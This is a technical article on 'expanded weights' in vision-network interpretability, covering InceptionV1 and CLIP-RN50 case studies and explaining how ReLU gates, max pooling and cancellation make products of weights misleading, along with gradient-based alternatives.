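Non-negative matrix factorisation can instead summarise all the channels at once, by approximating the weights as a combination of a few patterns. Voss and colleagues found that a handful of patterns often accounts for most of the variation in the weights, sometimes for a whole family of neurons. But one pattern can combine several unrelated things, as a polysemantic neuron does. The patterns also don't correspond to individual neurons, which makes the ReLUs harder to reason about. Each neuron under study gets its own set of patterns, so comparing neurons requires converting the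 patterns back to channels.

What a channel detects can't be identified from its number alone, so Voss and colleagues label each top-ranked channel with a feature visualisation, an artificial image adjusted until it strongly excites the neuron. They compare these images to variable names in a program. A labelled map of weights can show, for example, that a neuron responds to curves of one orientation at the top of its field of view and another at the bottom.

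### Software

Chris Olah's notebook accompanying *Visualizing Weights* uses TensorFlow and Lucid. Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim wrote a second notebook for PyTorch, based on its interpretability library, Captum. Captum's development code includes a PyTorch version of the expanded-weights calculation, in pull request 574 from December 2020. It has options for the first two steps of the procedure, which are replacing max pooling with average pooling and replacing ReLUs with layers that do nothing. Work on the development code continued into 2022, when a contributor opened several pull requests labeled "Optim-wip" in May and June.

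PyTorch has an unrelated system called ExpandedWeights. It computes a separate gradient for each training example, as PyTorch's *An Efficient Way to Compute Per Sample Gradients* explains.

### When skipping layers helps

Expanded weights are useful for studying connections between non-adjacent layers, or ones that the network stores in several pieces. Four kinds of architecture or behaviour produce such connections.

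In InceptionV1, expanded weights are mainly used to skip over bottleneck layers, whose neurons are often polysemantic and therefore hard to describe. For example, neurons in mixed3b's 5×5 branch take their input from a bottleneck with 32 channels. Multiplying the weights into and out of that bottleneck connects each neuron to mixed3a's 256 channels, many of which researchers can describe.

The individual weights around a bottleneck are also hard to interpret by size. Multiplying a bottleneck channel's bias and incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's behavior, so a large incoming weight may mean nothing by itself. This rescaling doesn't affect the product of the incoming and outgoing weights, because the two factors cancel.

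The argument would be even stronger if the bottleneck had no ReLU. The network could then replace two bottleneck channels with their sum and difference, adjust the outgoing weights to match, and compute the same function. What a single channel detects would not be well defined, but the product of the incoming and outgoing weights would stay the same through any such change. InceptionV1's ReLUs rule out most of these changes, so its bottleneck channels might have had clear meanings, but researchers who examined them found that they often don't.

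The 5×5 branch of mixed3b stores 84,992 weights, 8,192 into the bottleneck and 76,800 out of it. Multiplying them to skip the bottleneck gives an expanded array with 5 × 5 × 256 × 96 = 614,400 entries, about seven times as many. These entries aren't independent, because everything passes through 32 channels. For any one offset, the 96×256 matrix of expanded weights has a rank of at most 32, so all 96 of its rows are linear combinations of the same 32 vectors.

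**Separable convolutions** split one convolution into two cheaper ones. A common version first applies one small kernel to each channel separately, then mixes the channels with a 1×1 convolution. Neither array describes the full connection: the first has positions but no mixing of channels, and the second has mixing but no positions. If *D* holds the first set of weights and *P* the second, the expanded weight is

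$$E[d,i,k] = D[d,i]\;P[i,k]$$

Each input channel has only one intermediate channel, so there is no sum over intermediate channels. All later neurons therefore share the same spatial pattern for input channel *i*, and differ only in its strength and sign. Another version splits a square kernel into a column and a row. For example, multiplying the column [1, 2, 1] by the row [1, 0, −1] gives a 3×3 kernel with the rows [1, 0, −1], [2, 0, −2] and [1, 0, −1]. This is a standard detector of vertical edges, and it is easier to recognise from the full kernel than from the separate column and row.

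**Residual connections**, which InceptionV1 doesn't have, add a block's input to its output. If two linear blocks have the matrices *A* and *B*, the whole computes

$$(I + B)(I + A) = I + A + B + BA$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, which passes the input through unchanged. The four terms are the four routes: around both blocks, through the first only, through the second only, and through both. An early layer can thus affect a much later one directly, with no stored array for the connection. Transformers consist largely of connections of this kind, and virtual weights measure them.

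**Nearly linear intermediate layers** result more from how neurons behave than from the architecture. Sometimes several intermediate neurons do similar work and stay active on the images of interest, so together they act much like a plain sum. Their combined effect can then be simpler than their separate ones. Voss and colleagues give the example of a neuron that combines several detectors of black and white versus colour, whose joint role becomes clear only one layer further back. The weights don't show whether a layer is nearly linear, so a researcher has to check the activations.

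### When the result is exact

If every step between two layers is linear, the expanded weight is the true effect, for every image and for changes of any size. Convolutions with any stride, average pooling, concatenation, residual additions and batch normalisation after training all count as linear. The two neurons' own ReLUs don't affect this, because an expanded weight, like an ordinary one, describes how the earlier neuron's output after its ReLU affects the later neuron's sum before its ReLU.

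If there are ReLUs between the layers, the product of the weights can still be exact on a particular image if every ReLU on the relevant paths is active and the change is too small to turn any of them off. If there is also max pooling between the layers, the product is generally wrong about single positions even under these conditions, because the average pooling that replaces it spreads one position's effect over the whole window.

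InceptionV1's bottlenecks don't meet the first condition, and nothing guarantees the second. Write $R[i,j]$ for the weight from mixed3a channel *i* to bottleneck channel *j*, and $S[u,j,k]$ for the weight from there to neuron *k* at offset *u*. On a real image, the gradient from channel *i* to neuron *k* at that offset is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{32} g_j\, R[i,j]\, S[u,j,k]$$

where $g_j$ is the gate of bottleneck channel *j* at that position, 1 if open and 0 if closed. The expanded weight is the same sum with all 32 gates set to 1. The full 5×5 patch involves 25 × 32 = 800 gates.

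In the small network where A fed Y through two ReLUs, one closed gate was enough to give the product the wrong sign. Closed gates affect a ranking less than they affect the individual values. If they removed about the same share of every mixed3a channel's connection, the order would stay the same, and a researcher could still find a neuron's strongest inputs. Checking whether InceptionV1's gates behave like this requires its activations on real photographs, and *Visualizing Weights* doesn't report how often the bottleneck gates are open.

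## What expanded weights showed in vision networks

Few published studies report expanded weights in vision networks. Most come from the Distill team and concern the early layers of InceptionV1, where the team already had labels for many neurons. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in early vision. A group of students later tried the method on CLIP, whose image network has a different architecture.

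### A detector for black and white at the centre

Neuron 208 of mixed3b responds to patches that are black and white in the middle. *Visualizing Weights* first shows it with its five strongest inputs from mixed3a, which distinguish black and white from colour. Voss and colleagues then calculated the expanded weights from conv2d2, one layer further back, and displayed the top eighteen, which together make the neuron respond to an absence of colour in the centre.

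*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the same kind of circuit. The network forms detectors, in several orientations, for black and white on one side and colour on the other. It then combines them into neurons that detect a black-and-white centre surrounded by colour, or the reverse.

A one-dimensional example shows why multiplying helps here. Suppose one intermediate detector has the kernel [1, −1] on a colour channel, so that colour on its left excites it and colour on its right inhibits it. A second detector has the mirror image, [−1, 1]. If a later neuron adds the first detector at one position to the second detector one step to the right, the expanded kernel is

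$$[1, -1, 0] + [0, -1, 1] = [1, -2, 1]$$

Colour in the middle inhibits the later neuron, and colour on either side excites it. Without the one-step shift, the two kernels would cancel to zero, much as they do for the boundary detector mixed3b 345.

The interpretation of neuron 208 fits its feature visualization, but Voss and colleagues report no experiment that tests it. They could, for instance, have shown the network grey discs on coloured backgrounds, or removed the eighteen channels and measured the change. Those channels are also less than a tenth of the 192 in conv2d2.

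### Smooth patterns across several layers

Voss and colleagues also expanded the weights from conv2d1 to neuron 268 of mixed3b. By the growth formula, each map can be up to 17 positions on a side. The maps have smooth spatial structures that reminded the researchers of electron orbitals. They say they didn't cherry-pick the example and that most expanded weights across several layers look like this. They couldn't interpret the patterns but took them as a hint of rich spatial structure on the scale of multiple layers.

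Some of the smoothness probably comes from the calculation. Average pooling spreads each weight over nine positions. Adding up paths can have a similar effect, because more combinations of offsets lead to the middle of a map than to its edges. For example, convolving three [1, 1, 1] kernels together gives [1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1]. Running the same calculation on an untrained network would show how much of the pattern comes from training, but Voss and colleagues don't report this comparison. The real signal also passes through as many as four ReLUs between these two layers, so it's unclear how closely the maps describe what neuron 268 does on a photograph.

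### Bottlenecks and high-low frequency detectors

A more modest use of expanded weights is to skip a bottleneck layer, which Voss and colleagues say they had been doing implicitly in the earlier examples of their article. Distill's overview of early vision explicitly does the same for neurons in the 5×5 branches of mixed3a and mixed3b. For neurons in the pooling branches, it copies each weight to every position in the pooling window.

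*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) gives the fullest account of an investigation using expanded weights. It examines fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse or smooth texture on the other, as when a sharp object stands against a blurred background. Each neuron responds most strongly to a certain orientation, which could arise in at least two ways. The network might place two unoriented texture detectors side by side, or combine detectors that are already oriented.

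To find out, the researchers multiplied the weights of the 1×1 bottleneck by those of the 3×3 convolution that follows it. The strongest inputs from conv2d2 fell into two groups, one for high-frequency textures and one for low-frequency textures. In positions where one group excites a detector, the other inhibits it. All the detectors use the same two groups, with the spatial pattern rotated, which supports the first explanation. Expanding the weights back to conv2d1 gave a similar split.

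Neuron 181 of conv2d2 was an exception. It detects contrasts in texture and already has a spatial structure. If the network were using that structure, the researchers would have expected a positive stripe down the middle of the neuron's weights to mixed3a 70. Instead, the weights followed the pattern of the high-frequency group, so examining them corrected a guess based on the neuron's label.

The researchers also summarised each group as a factor, a weighted combination of conv2d2 neurons, and tested the two factors on synthetic images of varying frequency and angle. One factor responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, and both mostly ignored the angle. Tests on separate images with a different frequency on each side confirmed that the mixed3a neurons prefer particular orientations. These experiments are good evidence about what the inputs and outputs detect, but they don't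 measure how strongly the inputs drive the outputs, which the article still estimates from the product of the weights.

A bottleneck forces every connection through fewer channels, which might make the weights look simpler than they are. To address this possibility, the researchers factorised the weights of similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. They found a high-frequency and a low-frequency factor in all three networks, including those without this bottleneck.

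They also acknowledge that removing the non-linear steps is "not a great approximation of the model's behavior", but write that it gives a reasonable intuition for what would happen if the intermediate neurons had fired, meaning that every gate was open.

### The "cap" unit in CLIP-RN50

In 2021, three students, Sidney Hough, Kevin Liu and Jack Ryan, used expanded weights on CLIP-RN50, with Voss as their mentor. CLIP pairs an image network with a text network and learns to match pictures to captions. OpenAI had found neurons in CLIP that respond to one idea in several forms. A "Spider-Man" neuron, for example, responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic book character. The students wanted to know how the network builds these neurons.

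CLIP-RN50's image network is a ResNet, a chain of blocks whose residual connections, or shortcuts, carry the input around a few convolutions. Each of the 2,048 units in the last layer therefore has two immediate inputs, one from the final convolution and one from the shortcut.

The students calculated the expanded weights between pairs of units and ranked the connections by the magnitude of the resulting maps, without making much use of the spatial patterns. Ranking by the average weight gave roughly similar results. One of the first units they could make sense of was 4/2/6/2, where the numbers stand for the layer, the block, the operation and the channel. It responds to hats and to words such as "cap" and "famous". They traced it to two earlier convolutional units, with these strongest connections:

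| Unit | Responds to | Strongest positive connections | Strongest negative connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/1/5/2, which reaches the "cap" unit by the shortcut | Hats, especially woollen ones | Dome; clothes rack or aisle | Sombrero; boots |
| 4/2/5/2, in the final convolution | Trucks and swear words, and hats to a lesser extent | Skateboarder; cruise ship | A unit with no clear meaning; computer chip |

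The students suggested that the "cap" unit may detect roundness partly through the dome detector, and that the network separates caps sharply from sombreros. This is plausible, but other results would have been easy to explain too. If boots had been among the positive connections, one could have said that the unit draws on clothing in general. The labels are also imprecise. The "computer chip" unit also responds to wind turbines, oil and shipping containers, so its negative weight could mean several things. The students could have tested the idea by removing the dome unit and checking whether the response to round hats fell, but they don't report doing so.

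In another of the students' examples, the size of the weights was a poor guide to activity. Unit 4/2/6/34 responds to the word "you" and to bloody wounds. The response to the word comes from the shortcut, and the response to wounds comes from the final convolution. The network adds the two, so both have a weight of 1. Yet when the students ran the unit's feature visualization through the network, the shortcut supplied 99.66% of the total. They doubted the reliability of this measurement. Still, about 86% of the channels in the last layer got more than 90% of their input from the shortcut on their own feature visualizations. For most of those units, the expanded weights into the final convolution therefore explain only a small part of the response.

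### Histograms with two peaks

The students also calculated expanded weights forward, from one unit to all the units of a later layer, and plotted them in a histogram. In most layers, the histogram had a single peak near zero. In the final convolutional layer, 4/2/5, it had two peaks, one positive and one negative, with few connections near zero. The change was sudden in all three units they displayed. They didn't find it in the last convolution of any other block, though they looked at only a small set of examples. The two peaks were clearer when the starting unit came from an earlier layer.

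Their tentative explanation was that most of the network builds versatile features and the last part combines them. The two peaks could also simply result from multiplying many matrices, because one pattern can come to dominate the product. Nearly every starting unit then has the same profile of connections, apart from scale and sign. If that profile had two peaks at 4/2/5, all the histograms there would too, and the peaks would be clearer in longer products. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation against the network's activations.

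### ReLUs on the residual path

A ResNet strains the method more than its shortcuts might suggest. If the shortcut were purely linear, the product for that route would be exact. But a ResNet applies a ReLU after each addition:

$$a_{n+1} = \max(0,\; a_n + F_n(a_n))$$

Here $a_n$ is the input to block *n* and $F_n$ is its convolutions, with ReLUs between them. Suppose a unit receives 3 from the shortcut and −4 from the convolutions. The sum is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so a small change in the shortcut's signal has no effect, but the expanded weight along the shortcut is still 1. If the convolutions had supplied −1, the output would be 2 and the weight of 1 would be correct for small changes.

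So even the most direct route has a gate at the end of every block. The gate has little effect where the shortcut supplies nearly all of a positive sum, as it did for most of the last layer's channels on their feature visualizations. The problem grows with distance. A ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, and a signal can go through or around the convolutions in each, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 routes at the level of blocks alone. An expanded weight sums them all as if every gate were open, so the histograms that start in early layers depend most on this assumption.

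### How researchers checked the readings

The circuits team tested some of its explanations with experiments. Olah reported that removing a detector for right-facing animal heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right. He and his colleagues also wrote a small program that set the weights of hundreds of artificial neurons over five layers, following their account of how InceptionV1 detects curves. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), these hand-built neurons respond to synthetic curves of many sizes and orientations much as InceptionV1's own neurons do.

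The two experiments are strong evidence that the team understood curve detection, but neither tests an expanded weight. Removing a neuron cuts all its connections at once, and a hand-built copy could work well without matching the strength of any one connection in the original. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) calls the Distill work a promising template and credits it with "strong visual intuition", which seems true of the maps too.

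A more direct test would remove the inputs with the largest expanded weights and compare the damage with removing the same number of random inputs. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) made this kind of comparison in a vision transformer, using circuits found by its own method. Removing the circuit nodes lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 for random nodes.

There is some reason to doubt that size alone identifies the important connections. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) ranked individual weights by size and by the accuracy lost when each was set to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by only about 25%, where chance would give 10%. Large weights did matter as a group. In one ResNet-18, adding a constant to the largest tenth lowered accuracy by 45 points, compared with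 6 for a random tenth. The accuracy ranking is noisy, though, because zeroing one weight in a large network changes accuracy very little. The study also tested only single weights, so products of weights could do better or worse.

Later studies of vision networks have often measured contributions on real images instead. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) did this for channels throughout a ResNet-50, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. It averaged gradients as the input changed gradually from a baseline to the actual image, so the calculation accounted for the gates.

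Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, extended this approach to single paths. They multiply the derivatives along a path and add up the result over the same gradual change. In a linear network, this gives the product of the weights times the change in the input. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, they found a neuron that was active on images of 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for 3, because the large positive and negative contributions of its 16,384 onward paths nearly cancelled.

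## How ReLUs and pooling make the product misleading

An expanded weight is a single number, but the real connection between two neurons changes from image to image because ReLUs and max pooling block different paths between them. How misleading the number is depends on which paths are open and how often.

### The average gradient

Take two layers with one layer of ReLUs between them. For an input *x*, put the ReLUs' gates, each 1 or 0, on the diagonal of a matrix *D(x)*, with zeros everywhere else. The gradient from the earlier layer to the later one is then

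$$W_2\,D(x)\,W_1$$

and the expanded weights, $W_2W_1$, are the same expression with every gate open.

In the earlier example with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, the expanded weight from the second input to the first output was 2. With ReLUs on the hidden units, the gradient is 2 only when both units are active. It is −1 when only the first is active, 3 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is.

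Now average the gradient over a set of inputs. The weights don't change, so only the gates need averaging:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[W_2\,D(x)\,W_1\right] = W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(p_1, \dots, p_n)\,W_1$$

Here $p_j$ is the firing rate of intermediate neuron *j*, the share of inputs on which it is active. If all the intermediate neurons have the same firing rate *p*, the average gradient is $p\,W_2W_1$. The expanded weights are then too large by a factor of 1/p, but they have the right signs and ranking. The neurons don't have to fire independently, because each path has only one gate.

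Equal firing rates are sufficient but not strictly necessary. Let $c_j$ be the product of the two weights on the path through neuron *j*, and let $\bar{p}$ be the mean firing rate. The average gradient between two neurons is

$$\sum_j p_j c_j = \bar{p}\sum_j c_j + n\,\mathrm{Cov}(p, c)$$

The first term is proportional to the expanded weight. The second is the error, which disappears if firing rates are unrelated to path products. In a wide layer, this may be roughly true for many pairs of neurons, even if the rates vary a lot. This is less likely when a few paths dominate the sum.

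With two gated layers, the gradient is $W_3\,D_2(x)\,W_2\,D_1(x)\,W_1$, and a path transmits a signal only when both of its gates are open. Equal firing rates within each layer no longer guarantee that the average gradient is proportional to the product of the weights, because two neurons that each fire on half the inputs may always fire together or never do. If the gates are also independent across layers, every path is open with the same probability, $p_1p_2$, and the average gradient is again proportional to the product.

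Weights tend to make neurons' firing dependent. A positive weight makes the later neuron more likely to fire when the earlier one does, and a negative weight makes it less likely. Suppose a source neuron has a weight of 1 to both H1 and H2. H1 excites a neuron K with a weight of 1, H2 inhibits K with a weight of −1, and K has a weight of 1 to the output. The two path products are 1 and −1, so the expanded weight is 0. Suppose also that H1, H2 and K each fire on half the inputs, with K and H1 active together on 40% of inputs and K and H2 on only 10%. The average gradient is then 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The inhibitory path contributes less to the average because H2 tends to switch K off, which blocks the path.

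Each extra layer also makes open paths rarer. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2020) reports that neuron 379 of mixed3b in InceptionV1 was active in 11% of cases. If three ReLUs in a row were each active that often, independently of one another, the whole path would be open in about one in 750 cases.

### The same assumption in the theory of training

A few years before the circuits project, mathematicians assumed equal and independent path activity for another purpose. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, wanted to explain why large networks reach similarly good solutions from different starting weights. They wrote a ReLU network's output as a sum over paths:

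$$Y = q\sum_i\sum_j X_{i,j}\,A_{i,j}\prod_{k=1}^{H} w^{(k)}_{i,j}$$

Here *q* is a scaling constant, $X_{i,j}$ is the value of input *i*, where path *j* starts, and the last factor is the product of the *H* weights on the path. $A_{i,j}$ is 1 if every gate on the path is open and 0 otherwise. They then assumed that every path has the same probability ρ of being open, independently of the inputs. Averaging over the gates replaces each $A_{i,j}$ with ρ, which leaves a linear model. Its coefficients are the expanded weights from the inputs to the output, multiplied by the constant qρ.

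This assumption is stronger than the average gradient requires. It is enough that all paths are open equally often, even if the gates depend on the image. Choromanska and colleagues averaged the output with the inputs held fixed, so they also needed the gates to be independent of the inputs.

They also assumed, for instance, that the inputs to different paths are independent even when the paths start at the same input. Under these assumptions, the network's error has the same form as the energy of a spin glass, a model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins. Mathematicians had already counted the minima of that energy. Choromanska and colleagues said some of the assumptions might be unrealistic, but reported that real networks behaved much like the model in simulations. Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015) later asked in *Open Problem* whether anyone could drop some of the assumptions.

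Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, called the independence assumption unrealistic because it means that no path's activity depends on the data. He added that the full set of assumptions removes both the non-linearity and the target outputs from the error formula. He dropped most of the assumptions, but still assumed that all paths are equally likely to be active and that their activity is independent of the inputs and weights. Then setting q = 1/ρ makes the ReLU network's expected output identical to that of a linear network, so he could apply his results for linear networks.

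Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020) described these assumptions as very strong in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, and tested the approach without restricting it to ReLUs. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work has stopped deriving explicit links to spin glasses and studies similar objects as simplified settings for gradient descent. The independence assumption can hold before training in a special case. *Spurious Local Minima of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2018) proves that path activity is independent of the training input when the starting weights are chosen randomly in a particular way.

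We should expect the gates in a trained image classifier to depend on the image, because they are what lets a ReLU network respond to a texture differently in different surroundings. A theory about how many minima a network has might still hold despite errors on individual paths, as long as those errors average out. But a researcher who reads the expanded weight between two particular neurons can't rely on that averaging.

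### Cancellation in the boundary detector mixed3b 345

An expanded weight can be exactly proportional to the average gradient and still hide a strong connection. Let two neurons L and R feed an output through two ReLUs:

$$y = \max(0,\, L - R) + \max(0,\, R - L)$$

The output is the size of the difference between L and R. As in the earlier absolute value example, the products along L's two paths are 1 and −1, so the expanded weight is 0. The gradient with respect to L is 1 when L is larger and −1 when R is larger. If each is larger half the time, the average gradient is also 0, even though L affects the output whenever the two differ.

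Changing one sign removes the problem. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, give an example in which the second ReLU is subtracted instead of added. With L and R, their formula becomes

$$\max(0,\, L - R) - \max(0,\, R - L) = L - R$$

Both paths from L now have a product of 1, so the expanded weight is 2. Exactly one gate is open at any time, so the gradient is always 1. The expanded weight has the right sign and is too large only by the expected factor of two. The hidden neurons and their gates are the same in both networks, so we can't tell whether cancellation is a problem from how often the gates open.

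Voss and colleagues found cancellation of this kind in InceptionV1. Neuron 345 of mixed3b detects vertical boundaries between objects. Its inputs include mixed3a's high-low frequency detectors. The finer texture may be on either side of a boundary, and detectors for both arrangements excite neuron 345.

Neuron 89 of conv2d2, two layers before mixed3b 345, belongs to the group that detects high-frequency textures. It excites one kind of high-low frequency detector from the left and inhibits it from the right, and it does the reverse for the mirror-image kind. In a simplified one-dimensional version, the kernels from neuron 89 to the two detectors are [1, −1] and [−1, 1]. Neuron 345 adds the two detectors together, so the expanded kernel is [0, 0]. Voss and colleagues show that conv2d2 89 has strong weights to the individual detectors, but its influence cancels out in the expanded weights to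 mixed3b 345.

On an actual image, neuron 89's effect depends on the surroundings. Suppose its activation is 5 on the left of a boundary and 1 on the right. In the simplified circuit, the first detector outputs 4 and the second 0, for a total of 4. Raising the left activation to 6 raises the total to 5. If the activations are instead 1 on the left and 5 on the right, raising the left one to 2 lowers the total from 4 to 3. Finer texture on the left can therefore strengthen or weaken the evidence for a boundary. A researcher who ranked conv2d2's channels by expanded weight would probably overlook neuron 89.

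This is probably not rare. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, mixed3b mainly uses these detectors to help detect boundaries. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the largest weights from them, eight take part in some kind of boundary detection. Later neurons often respond about equally to either arrangement.

A similar circuit exists near the input. Edge filters in conv2d0 usually come in pairs with opposite weights, one for each direction of contrast. Some neurons in conv2d1 add the outputs of both filters in a pair, so they respond to an edge no matter which side is dark. Their expanded weights from the pixels should largely cancel, even though the neurons detect edges.

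### Paths that are open at different rates

When firing rates differ, the expanded weight can have the opposite sign to the average gradient. Suppose two paths connect a pair of neurons. The first has a weight product of 0.9 and is open on 2% of inputs, and the second has a weight product of −0.4 and is open on 50%. The expanded weight is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which suggests moderate excitation, but the average gradient is 0.02 × 0.9 − 0.50 × 0.4 = −0.182.

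If the two gates are independent, these are the possible gradients:

| First path | Second path | Share of inputs | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | 1% | 0.5 |
| Open | Closed | 1% | 0.9 |
| Closed | Open | 49% | −0.4 |
| Closed | Closed | 49% | 0 |

The expanded weight is correct on one input in a hundred.

Multiplying each path by its firing rate would correct the average. For a ReLU, the firing rate is the average slope over the data, so this is the correction Mak and Blanning proposed for sigmoid networks in 1998. It requires only one number per intermediate neuron if there is a single gated layer, but with more layers it requires the rate at which each whole path is open.

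But the average gradient isn't always what we want to measure. The first path may be open only on the rare images where the connection matters, and on those the effect is positive. Curve detectors show how much rare cases can matter. Cammarata and colleagues found that most of neuron 379's activations were weak and that strong ones were many orders of magnitude rarer. But when they weighted each activation by its size, full and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average output. Counting only how often the neuron fires would give a weak activation the same weight as a strong response to a clear curve.

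### A neuron that never fires with its source

A large product can also run through a neuron that is silent whenever the source is active. Let source A affect the output through one hidden neuron:

$$H = \max(0,\, 4A - 10B + 3C), \qquad Y = 5H$$

The expanded weight from A to Y is 4 × 5 = 20. Suppose that in the data, B is always at least as active as A, and C is never active at the same time as A. If A = 2, B = 3 and C = 0, the sum inside the ReLU is 8 − 30 = −22, so H outputs zero. Setting A to zero or doubling it leaves H at zero. A does not affect Y on any input in the data.

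The firing rate of H doesn't reveal this. When C = 4 and the other two are zero, the sum is 12 and H fires. If 30% of inputs are like this, the average gradient from A to Y is 0.3 × 20 = 6. The gradient is correct because a small increase in A would raise Y on those inputs, but A is always zero there.

To detect the problem, a researcher has to check whether H's gate is open on the inputs where A is active. Multiplying the gradient by A's activation on each input does this automatically. The result is always zero, because either H's gate is closed or A is inactive. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) uses this method to estimate a neuron's effect on an output in InceptionV1.

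*High-Low Frequency Detectors* defends expanded weights as a guide to what would happen if the intermediate neurons fired. That defence is reasonable when those neurons sometimes fire along with the source. In this example they never do, so the expanded weights describe a situation that doesn't occur.

### Averages in place of maxima

Max pooling also has gates, but they depend on comparisons between positions. In each window, the position with the largest activation has a gradient of 1, and the others have 0. Average pooling gives each position in a 3×3 window a gradient of 1/9. Using 1/9 for max pooling can be right on average if the position of the maximum is independent of the other gates, but it is wrong for every position on any single image.

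Take a window with activations of 6 and 3 and seven zeros:

| Activation | Gradient, max pooling | Gradient, average pooling | Gradient in proportion to activation | Fall in the maximum after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Each zero | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

Max pooling gives the largest activation nine times the gradient that average pooling does. But removing that activation lowers the maximum by only 3, because the second-largest becomes the new maximum, so the true gradient also poorly predicts the effect of ablation.

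Overlapping windows can produce a cancellation of their own. In one dimension, suppose a neuron subtracts one window from the next:

$$y = \max(a_1, a_2, a_3) - \max(a_3, a_4, a_5)$$

The output's gradient with respect to the shared position $a_3$ is 1 when $a_3$ is the largest value in the first window only, and −1 when it is the largest in the second window only. The expanded weights miss this influence because they replace the maxima with averages, which gives [1, 1, 0, −1, −1] divided by 3, with a weight of 0 at $a_3$.

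### Gradients in place of products

Voss and colleagues acknowledge that expanded weights mislead when the non-linear structure matters. They name three gradient-based alternatives but leave the details to a future article.

One alternative is to find the largest gradient that any input can produce between two neurons, called the "best case" excitation. For y = |L − R|, it is 1. The lowest possible gradient is −1, so together the two values show both the positive and negative effects that the expanded weight hides.

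These extremes are hard to compute. A connection through a single bottleneck in mixed3b's 5×5 branch has 32 gates at each offset, which gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations of open and closed gates. Many of them may be impossible. In the earlier network where A fed Y through two ReLUs with path products of 2 and −3, the second gate opened only when the first was already open, so the lowest gradient was −1, not −3. Ordinary gradient-based search helps little, because in a network of ReLUs and max pooling the gradient stays constant until a gate switches, so it doesn't indicate which way to change the image. A search can also end at an artificial image unlike anything in the data. In the example with A, B and C, the best case is 20, which no image containing A reaches.

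Another alternative is to take the gradient on one particular example. This needs only one forward and one backward pass, and it uses the gates that are open on that example. On an image with a sharp object to the right of a blurred background, it should show that texture on the left inhibits the boundary detector. But the result applies only to small changes to that one image, and max pooling makes it messy. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that InceptionV1's strided max pooling introduces noise and checkerboard patterns into its gradients. To avoid this in its diagrams, the article divides the gradient among the positions in a window in proportion to their activations, as in the fourth column of the table above, and cancels out the checkerboard. These steps make the maps easier to read, but the result is no longer the true gradient.

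The third alternative is to calculate gradients on many examples and factor them into a few common patterns, one for each major case. For y = |L − R|, every gradient with respect to L and R is either (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Requiring the factorisation to use non-negative coefficients keeps these two cases separate. Otherwise, a single pattern would describe both, since one gradient is the negative of the other.

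Voss and colleagues note that basic factoring of a boundary detector's weights puts detectors for both directions of frequency change in one component. Factoring the gradients instead can separate the two directions, because on most images only one is active at a given place.

This alternative is the most informative of the three, but it takes the most work. The gradient from conv2d2 to one neuron of mixed3b has up to 69,312 non-zero entries, so 10,000 images would yield up to about 693 million numbers for that neuron. A researcher also has to choose the images and the number of patterns, and work out what each pattern means. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* factors activations one image at a time and warns that the resulting groups don't carry over to other images. Patterns that hold across a whole dataset may be harder to find. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*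 pursues a similar goal by removing kernels. It finds smaller subcircuits for a single feature, each responsible for the feature's response to different inputs, and uses them to separate the meanings of polysemantic features.

### Absolute weights as a bound and a warning

There is also a check for cancellation that needs no images. Tsang and colleagues multiply the absolute values of the weights:

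$$z = |w^y|^\top\,|W^{(L)}|\cdots|W^{(\ell+1)}|$$

Here $w^y$ holds the weights into the output, and $W^{(\ell+1)}$ to $W^{(L)}$ are the weight matrices above layer ℓ. Each entry of *z* belongs to one neuron in layer ℓ, and they prove that the gradient from that neuron to the output can never be larger in size than the entry. The gradient is a sum over paths, and each term is a product of weights and slopes. A ReLU's slope is never above 1, so no term can be larger than the product of its absolute weights, and the sum can't be larger than the total of those products. The same holds for sigmoids and any other function whose slope stays between −1 and 1.

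The bound also covers large changes, such as ablation. In the network with path products of 2 and −3, the absolute product is 5. Lowering A from 6 to 0 can therefore change Y by at most 30, and the actual change was 7.

Tsang and colleagues adapted the idea behind Garson's algorithm to find interactions, which are pairs or groups of inputs whose joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects. They scored each group at a hidden neuron by combining the group's weights into that neuron with the absolute product from the neuron to the output. In a test on simulated data with 1,000 inputs and a network with five hidden layers, a pair that interacted had a 98.4% chance of ranking above one that didn't. Absolute products can therefore be useful in a deeper network, though the score also depended on the input weights, and the training included a penalty that suppressed unimportant connections.

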